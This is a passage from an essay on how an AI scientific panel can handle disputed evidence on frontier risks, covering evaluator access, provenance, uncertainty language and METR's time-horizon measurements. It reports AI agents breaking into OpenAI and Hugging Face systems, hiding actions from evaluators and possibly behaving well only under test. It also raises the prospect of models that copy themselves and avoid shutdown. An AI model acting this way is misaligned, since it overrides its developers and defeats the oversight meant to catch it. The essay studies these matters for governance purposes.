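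The panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreement, and it sometimes did this well. On jobs, it cited both an American study, in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 15% in occupations exposed to AI, and a Danish study that found almost no effect. Its treatment of frontier risks is much less informative. The phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" is compatible with a probability of 1% or of 50%. A general disclaimer covering every topic describes the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

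Readers cannot tell from this whether the Chinese, Russian or industry members doubted the warnings about losing control, or whether the argument was about something else. If all of them accepted the warnings, the panel left out the evidence most likely to persuade a sceptical government.

### The brief on the OpenAI incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. AI agents are systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, and no human directed the individual steps of the break-ins. The panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

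The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It treated the incident as a warning of one way people could lose control of AI, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. Researchers call this conflict misalignment. Bengio argued that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system for the first time: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

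The panel offered two readings, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations press release on the panel's brief. The "default interpretation" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were falling behind. The more serious possibility was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If so, an agent might one day understand a safeguard and plan around it.

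The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was fairly sure about the past but much less sure about the future. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel concluded only that people's success in stopping these agents does not show that they will keep control of more capable ones, and it refused to treat its uncertainty as reassuring. It made no recommendations, but reviewed what aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity do after accidents.

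The press release went further, announcing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a large claim to rest mainly on one company's failure. Oweke notes that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and this one came out as an "advance unedited version". Publishing quickly had an obvious advantage, since the governments were all in New York that week. But the WHO's joint study team also announced its verdict on the Wuhan laboratories before its report was ready, and people can hold a body to a press statement for years.

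### A misaligned system or a careless company

Two weeks later the Umeå critics Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) published a different reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did not fail, because harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving it a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. In their view the panel presented a failure of security and oversight, for which a company should answer, as a technical mystery.

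Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's vocabulary. The panel wrote in its brief that words such as "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind, but it also described agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the sake of the group. Tucker and colleagues argue that an agent's written reasoning is only plausible text and that nobody should read motives into it.

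The panel and its critics agree on more than the critics suggest. The panel's own default interpretation was careless security, and a system that takes harmful shortcuts to reach its goal is what most researchers mean by a misaligned one. A company can also be fully responsible for a system it did not understand, as a chemical firm is for a reaction it failed to predict. The two sides disagree about what to do next. If ordinary security and the threat of lawsuits still work on more capable agents, the critics are right that the panel focused on the wrong problem. But if agents learn to find security holes faster than people can close them, punishing the company afterwards will not be enough.

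The panel did consider lawsuits, which it called an established way to make companies bear the cost of unsafe activity. But it wrote that with advanced AI it is hard to prove what caused a loss or what reasonable care would have been, and that a loss could exceed what any one firm can pay. The critics have a strong case against the language, because a sceptical government can quote "willingly" to discredit the whole brief. But outsiders can document that an agent hid an action from an evaluator without settling whether the agent has a mind.

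Tucker and colleagues also suspect that AI developers gain from admitting failures, because such stories make their products look powerful. That would weaken the admissions as evidence, since a company's admission carries most weight when it runs against the company's interest. The suspicion seems partly right. A developer may enjoy publicizing how ingenious its agents were, but it gains nothing from admitting poor security to customers and regulators. Hugging Face, the victim, had no reason to exaggerate the abilities of OpenAI's agents.

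If the panel had named OpenAI as the culprit, as the OPCW named the Syrian air force, Washington could have called the finding an attack on an American company. By discussing the technology instead, the panel gave others a reason to suspect that it goes easy on companies.

### Members' ties to industry

That suspicion has some basis in the membership. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. All four are listed under other nationalities, since the two members listed under the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are university professors. The limit of two members per affiliation does not exclude them if they work for different firms. The panel also has a tie to Chinese industry through Jian Wang, one of its two Chinese members, who founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business.

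Having AI company employees on a panel makes a reassuring report less convincing, but their signatures strengthen a warning about their employers' products. Excluding them would also deprive the panel of knowledge, because so little of the evidence is public.

The most serious accusation came four days after the brief, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Some of the money for AI safety research does come from early investors in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, was among the first donors to Bengio's LawZero.

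Such ties can bias a panel in either direction. An investor in Anthropic such as Tallinn might want the panel to go easy on the company. But he has also spent years paying for work on the dangers of AI, so a reader in Washington or Beijing may worry more that such donors want alarming conclusions. Whatever critics think of the September brief's emphasis, it is hard to explain as a favour to OpenAI.

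The UN's answer, published in its *FAQ*, is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The resolution requires these disclosures at nomination and throughout the term. It asks for donations to be made public but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Outsiders therefore have to trust the UN's judgement of which interests matter, and may first learn of a member's ties from a journalist.

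### Unofficial dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, are AI's closest equivalent to Pugwash. Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first one in England in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Later meetings took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

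The participants speak as individuals. In Beijing they agreed on several "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Some of the Chinese participants are close to the government. Xue Lan, who signed the Beijing statement, chairs an expert committee that advises it on AI governance. Such ties limit what participants can say, as with the Soviet members of Pugwash, and make their agreement more informative.

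The organisers publish a joint statement after each meeting, whereas much of the value of the first Pugwash conferences came from unreported conversations. The meetings have so far kept to technical safety and avoided anything like Pugwash's proposal on Crimea. Their influence is hard to trace. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but officials had their own reasons to agree, and nobody has shown that the scientists' meetings brought it about.

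Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, brings scientists together on the narrower question of what research the field needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists, among other needs, ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI and secure facilities for testing. People who disagree about the size of a danger can still agree on what to measure, as the seismologists who designed the test-ban network did.

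These meetings draw on a small group of people. Bengio, Russell and Xue all contributed to the first Singapore document too. When two panels and two dialogues give a government the same warning, many of the same people may be behind it.

### Which governments trust which body

What governments have done so far gives a rough picture.

| Government | AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
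| United States | Declined to back it | Voted against the appointments |
| Britain and the EU | Back it, and Britain houses the secretariat | Voted for it, and Germany and Spain help to pay |
| China | Backs it | Voted for it and wants a focus on capacity-building |
| Russia | Takes no part | Voted for it and follows it closely |

The American government trusts neither body, for reasons that have little to do with how either has behaved. This is a serious loss because most of the leading developers are American, and the government could order or encourage them to share evidence. The companies have not entirely followed their government. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts of the incident, and without those accounts the panel would have had little to assess.

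Britain and the EU are the only large powers that clearly support both the UN panel and the AI Safety Report. Their support for the UN panel depends on its independence, which the EU's members called "essential to its legitimacy". Western governments probably find the AI Safety Report easier to rely on because they nominated many of its advisers. Russia and most developing countries have more reason to trust the UN panel, because every UN member had a say in creating it and their own nationals could apply to join.

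China takes part in both panels, but this is weak evidence that it trusts them. Attending and voting require little of Beijing, and its speech in February was about development. Neither panel has yet published a finding that singles out a Chinese company or contradicts an official Chinese position. Stronger evidence would be Chinese developers handing over their own safety tests, or Beijing accepting a brief on a Chinese system as critical as the one on OpenAI's.

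The panel has reason to put off such a brief if it wants to keep its supporters. Its next annual report is due in May 2027, and the General Assembly can decide whether the panel continues when it reviews the UN's digital agreement, in a session that opens that September.

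## How an AI panel can handle disputed evidence on frontier risks

The UN AI Panel could write a brief on a Chinese system as critical as its brief on OpenAI's agents only if the developer released the evidence. The evidence also goes out of date within months, because a company is often using a stronger model by the time outsiders have checked the last one. Some of it is unsafe to publish, since a full record of how a model helped to design a pathogen would help the next person who tried. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also cites commercial secrets, such as how much computing power a company uses in training, as a reason to withhold evidence.

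### What outsiders saw inside Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that also investigated the OpenAI incident, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

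METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR's team was not unanimous, and that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

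The evidence that readers can see is less conclusive. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Readers can accept "about twice" if they trust METR, but otherwise they have only a range that starts just above no change.

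Anthropic's public statements were less informative than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A panel that relied on the public statement would have missed how close Anthropic's estimate was to two, so panels should ask companies for their estimates and ranges as well as their conclusions.

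### Terms of access

Companies have offered outside evaluators very different terms.

| Arrangement | Staff and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | Anthropic could decline requests | Anthropic could redact anything not already public |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Six staff | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto, and redactions only in set categories |
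| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | OpenAI decides each request | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Six staff, four months | Restricted talks with employees | May explain the limits of its access |

Anthropic's October terms look the most generous. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian account, lists customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture among the categories that can be redacted. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are narrower than those for the November assessment, but nobody yet knows whether they would have left more of its evidence visible.

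OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a research group, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

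In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not cleared in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

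Companies sometimes agree to publish more. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has no important redactions beyond those it notes. But all four companies are American and chose Western evaluators, so an official in Beijing has little reason to treat the findings as neutral.

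### Rules a panel could adopt now

Since a panel can't compel access, it needs working rules that would make a suspicious government take its evidence seriously. In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues, the critics at Umeå University, made five proposals to the UN panel:

1. Publish how it weighs evidence, ranks topics and decides when members disagree, including what counts as consensus.
2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, submitted evidence and replies to expert comments.
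3. Set out competing scientific views where members disagree, with calibrated confidence language.
4. Publish members' interests and donors' amounts and conditions, and set up a standing committee that can exclude conflicted members from a topic.
5. Pool donations so that no government pays for a particular output, and separate the panel's science from its secretariat.

The panel could adopt the first three itself, but the other two depend on the UN Secretariat and member states. Publishing deliberations is the riskiest of the five, because a scientist from Russia or China may speak more freely when nobody at home can read the minutes, as Pugwash's founders understood. The panel could publish the evidence and its replies to reviewers, as the IPCC does, without recording who said what in its meetings.

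### Dates and claims

A panel should announce release dates before it knows what it will find, so that governments have less reason to suspect political timing. The UN panel's annual report already has a set date because it feeds into the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. A panel should also issue its press release and evidence together. The WHO's joint team announced its conclusion about the Wuhan laboratories seven weeks before it published its report.

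Some AI incidents will need an assessment before the next annual report. For these, the panel could set a fixed deadline, such as 60 days from its decision to investigate, with two weeks of that reserved for the company to reply. Iran's most reasonable complaint in 2025 was that the IAEA gave it too little time to answer. If the work is unfinished at the deadline, the panel can publish what it has and state what is missing, because governments will argue about the reason for any delay.

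Before it looks at the evidence, the panel should write down each claim it will test and what result would count against it. The WHO's joint team ranked a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" on a scale with no objective criteria, so nobody could say what would have changed the ranking. This step is harder for frontier risks because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to see whether a forecast was right, but a forecast depends on smaller claims that people can test now. For example, "AI agents may escape control" is too vague to refute, but researchers could test within a week the claim that a named model hides forbidden actions from its monitor in fewer than one run in a thousand.

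### Words that readers misread

The panel must then say how sure it is, and readers often misunderstand the words used for this. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" to mean at least 90%. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues published a study of how people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, understood IPCC sentences containing such terms. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated "very likely" and overestimated "very unlikely". The pattern was much the same in every country. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the word, people came closer to the intended meaning, and readers of different languages agreed more with one another.

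In a smaller 2013 study by Adam Harris and colleagues, Chinese readers' interpretations of the IPCC's terms were further from the official definitions than British readers' were. The UN panel released its summary in six languages, so a scale defined only in English could easily lead readers of different versions to understand the same warning slightly differently.

Later work shows that where the numbers appear matters. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the scale that American intelligence agencies use on 924 people. People's interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time when they had no guidance, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the word. It made little difference to give readers a separate table they could open, or a note that appeared when they hovered over the word.

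Officials often worry that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. In experiments published in 2020 by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, including one on the BBC's news website, giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while vague verbal doubt lowered it more. These studies tested the public, and a ministry's analysts may read more carefully, but ministers and journalists read summaries too.

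The panel should print a numerical range beside every probability word. A severe loss of control has no past cases to count, and the InterAcademy Council criticised the IPCC for attaching probabilities to statements with little evidence behind them. For that risk, the panel should give the range of its members' own estimates and label it as judgement. If the estimates ran from under 1% to 30%, readers would learn far more from that range than from the phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and they would see the disagreement that an average would hide.

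### Where a finding comes from

The IPCC missed the Himalayan glacier error because it cited a report without checking that report's source. An AI panel should attach a short note to every important finding stating who ran the test, who paid for it, who could change the text, and who else could repeat the test.

METR already does something similar. It began its September 2026 evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 by disclosing that it had taken no payment and that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text. METR (2026) also disclosed that it had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Readers can therefore see that the evaluation was mostly a check of the company's account.

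Who pays an evaluator also matters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

Such notes can make people discount good work. American doctors trusted a rigorous drug trial less when they learnt that a company had paid for it. The panel should therefore state in each note which result would benefit the source. A company's report that its own model failed a safety test deserves more weight than its report of a pass, but a reader who sees only "source: developer" will discount both.

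### Repeating the test across blocs

The American case on yellow rain rested on a laboratory whose results others could not repeat. Tests of AI systems are easier to repeat in one respect, because two teams can run the same test on the same version of a model in the same week, with no samples that decay in transit. Several Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download, so American teams can test those without permission, but Chinese teams need the companies' consent to test the leading American models.

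VentureBeat describes an exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic argued that no single team could think of every useful scenario. The two are competitors, but both are American, and a similar exchange with a Chinese company would have to satisfy two governments that worry about espionage. Singapore, which both sides already visit for scientific talks, might host one. A sensible first test would have little military value, such as checking whether a model notices that someone is testing it.

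The strongest objection to giving a panel confidential evidence is that it could leak. METR (2026) gives unreleased models animal codenames and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's answers. METR's *Updates* still record two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A UN panel of 40 part-time members would be easier to breach. It should hold as few secrets as possible, and for dangerous subjects such as biology it should send its questions to a few testers and receive only their answers.

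Repeating tests also requires people who know how tests go wrong, because two teams that make the same mistake can get the same wrong result. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said of METR's new access that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### Tests that opponents design together

The seismologists of 1959 had the same recordings and still disagreed along bloc lines, partly because they had never agreed which readings to count. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted a remedy he called adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design the experiment together and commit beforehand to what each possible result would mean.

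In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this on AI risk with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Over several weeks, both groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown.

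Neither side moved much towards the other. The researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them. It is still useful for governments to know that most of the disagreement is about what happens after 2030, which no test run today can settle.

Neuroscientists have taken the method further. Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on predictions and had neutral laboratories test them on 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted parts of both theories, but neither camp abandoned its theory. The work took years, which is too long for a question about this year's models, so an AI panel would need small tests that take weeks.

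If the panel looks for an opponent for every claim, it may also create false balance by promoting a view that hardly any specialist holds, as broadcasters once did with climate change. It should choose opponents based on the published work behind their position, never their nationality, because reserving seats by bloc would invite governments to send advocates.

### Dissent and blame

The OPCW would probably have lost less trust over Douma if it had published its inspector's dissent and its reasons for rejecting it. METR has shown part of how this could work for AI. METR (2026) published its objection that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions. In November, METR published its review of how the August report treated the same risks, so anyone can compare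 the two. An AI panel should go further and print the majority's answer beside each objection.

Some readers value agreement more than visible dissent. Researchers at Fudan University praised the UN panel's preliminary report because experts from many countries had reached "a high degree of scientific consensus" so quickly. Visible dissent would spoil that impression, and a government might instruct its nationals to dissent. To limit the damage, a dissenter should name the sentence in dispute and give evidence, and the panel should state how many members share the view. If a member only withdraws their name, as happened with the WHO's 2025 report on the origins of COVID-19, readers can't tell which findings are in dispute or why.

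The panel should also separate what happened from who was to blame and what governments should do. The OPCW's members split when it took on the job of naming culprits. The facts of an AI incident include which company's system did what, so the panel can record that and leave liability to courts and regulators. Critics will say this lets companies off lightly, and the Umeå group has already said something close to it. But a court can use a factual record that both blocs accept, and if the panel also assigned blame, the accused company's government would have a reason to reject that record.

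### Refusals and corrections

When China refused to give the WHO the laboratory records, the WHO's second group of experts could still list what it had asked for. Transluce has promised to report what it requested from OpenAI, what the company declined and how this affected Transluce's conclusions. An AI panel should keep a similar public log and send identical requests to every leading developer. A refusal by all of them would probably reflect ordinary commercial caution, but readers will want an explanation if only one declines.

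Companies may respond by cooperating less, and a detailed log would show spies which files are worth stealing. Listing only broad categories, such as "results of cyberattack tests", would reduce both risks. METR's method for redactions would also work for a panel, because it lets readers know whether a conclusion depends on something they cannot see.

An AI panel needs an error-correction rule that nobody can bend under pressure. The IPCC can take eight months or more to settle a disputed correction, which is about the life of an AI model. A panel could acknowledge a complaint within a week, have people who did not write the passage decide within a month, and leave the old wording visible. Company lawyers might flood it with complaints, so it should copy the IPCC's limit and correct only mistakes that the authors could have avoided at the time. Figures that were right when published can go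 out of date, so the panel could print an expiry date beside each one.

### A worked example: the doubling of task length

This treatment suits a claim in the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel wrote that "one study" had found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

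The figure comes from METR's method, in which researchers time skilled people on software tasks, then have AI agents attempt the same tasks. Agents usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the agent's time horizon. It then plots the horizons of successive systems against their release dates to measure how fast the horizon is growing.

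The panel's range seems to combine estimates for two periods, though it looks like uncertainty about one number. METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2024. After revising its method in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. Anyone extrapolating the trend needs to know which period the panel had in mind.

The panel's summary also leaves out the success rate, which makes an enormous difference.

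| System | Released | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 hours | 55 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6.5 hours | 47 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

The AI Safety Report gave a doubling time of seven months and forecast that systems would handle tasks of several hours by 2027, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. The forecast looks badly out of date against the 50% column, because systems had passed it by December 2025, but about right against the 80% column. Doubling every seven months from 70 minutes in February 2026 gives just under four hours a year later. Two panels could easily appear to contradict each other just because they had chosen different columns.

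The panel should then state what would refute the claim. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, a four-month doubling time predicts a horizon of about 160 hours (four working weeks) by May 2027, when the next annual report is due. A seven-month doubling time predicts about 53 hours (a little over one working week). A measured horizon well under 50 hours would count against the whole range.

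METR may not be able to measure the time horizons of the newest AI systems. It first put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, then lowered the estimate to 12. That interval covers four doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge the newest systems, and a title on its website describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Adding month-long tasks would be slow and expensive because METR would have to time skilled people on them.

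Researchers are even starting to have trouble finding people to time. In METR's (2026) newer study of whether AI makes programmers faster, some programmers avoided submitting tasks that they might have had to do without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

A provenance note for the claim would state that the non-profit that did the work receives free access and computing credit from the companies whose models it tests. Tucker and colleagues count the doubling time among the "developer-adjacent" evidence that the panel failed to flag. The note should also describe the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 97 of the original 170 came from a single set, METR's HCAST. Another 66 take a person one to 30 seconds each, and only seven were research problems of eight hours or more. The article also expresses doubt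 that the tasks resemble real engineering.

Experts on opposing sides could settle part of that dispute. METR and its critics might agree on 30 jobs from real software projects, write down what each side expects, and then ask the projects' maintainers whether they would accept the results. If the time horizons on those jobs were much shorter than METR's earlier estimates but doubled just as fast, METR would be right about the pace of progress, though its critics would be right that the estimates were too high. A Chinese laboratory could run the same jobs on the same models.

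The current evidence points to the faster end of the range, or beyond it. METR's November assessment suggests that one leading company has sped up considerably since October 2025, but it used a different measure, and nobody can convert its figure of 1.9 into a doubling time. The panel should present its remark about tasks that take days or weeks separately, as a forecast with a probability attached. A member who thinks that performance on software tasks is a poor guide to other work could add a dissent.

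A bad summary would undo this care. When the preliminary report came out, Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reported that AI's "task complexity is doubling every four to seven months", leaving out the qualifiers "one study" and "certain software tasks". The panel can't control news coverage, but it can write a short version that is hard to shorten further. For example, it could say that in METR's software tests, the jobs that the best AI agents finish half the time have doubled in length about every four months since 2023, and every seven months over the longer run.

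### What the steps could do to a government's belief

In the belief model, a government that sees a 30% chance of harm and a 50% chance that the body is biased raises its estimate of harm only to about 43% after the body reports harm. If the procedure cut the suspected chance of bias to 10%, the same report would raise the estimate to 67%. A government that acts only when harm is more likely than not would act on the report only in the second case.

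If a team from another bloc repeats the work, that can do as much without changing anyone's opinion of the panel. Suppose the government still suspects the panel at 0.5, but a second team, which it suspects at only 0.2, independently finds the same harm. The government's belief in the harm rises to about 71%. This calculation assumes that the two teams' honest mistakes are unrelated, which is generous when both use the same benchmark.

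The panel also needs to publish reassuring results. If it reports even once that a model passed a test, a suspicious government can see that the panel at least sometimes follows the evidence, which nobody could learn from reports that cover only dangers. The panel should commit in advance to tests that a model might pass, and publish passes as prominently as failures.

Nobody has measured how much any of these steps lowers a real government's suspicion, so the drop from 0.5 to 0.1 is an illustration. I expect repetition and admissions against interest to lower suspicion the most, and statements about independence to have very little effect.

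### Where the older cases do not help

The test-ban network can detect underground nuclear explosions from abroad because seismic waves cross borders without a government's consent. Data centres emit no comparable signal, so an AI panel's position is closer to that of the WHO investigators in Wuhan, who depended on the Chinese government for access to data.

The IAEA's inspectors work under agreements that states have signed. AI companies have signed no such agreements, and the US and Chinese governments both treat their leading AI developers as national assets. Outside evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, which the companies could withdraw.

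Climate scientists could check their early projections against decades of later temperatures. An AI panel cannot do this for the worst frontier risks, because they have not happened. Test results may also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while being tested. Even with perfect measurements of current systems, experts would still disagree about systems that nobody has built yet.

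Seismologists, using instruments that changed slowly, took more than 30 years to build the trust that the test-ban network now relies on. An AI panel may have to earn trust while the systems it measures change several times a year. It would do better to repeat a few simple tests on every new model than to keep designing new tests, because a long, consistent record is the easiest part of the seismologists' method to copy.

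Finally, no procedure will win over a government that objects to the panel for unrelated reasons. The Trump administration voted against the UN panel before the panel had met. Good rules may still matter to the 72 governments that did not vote, and to a later American administration that wants to know whether the panel's early reports were fair.
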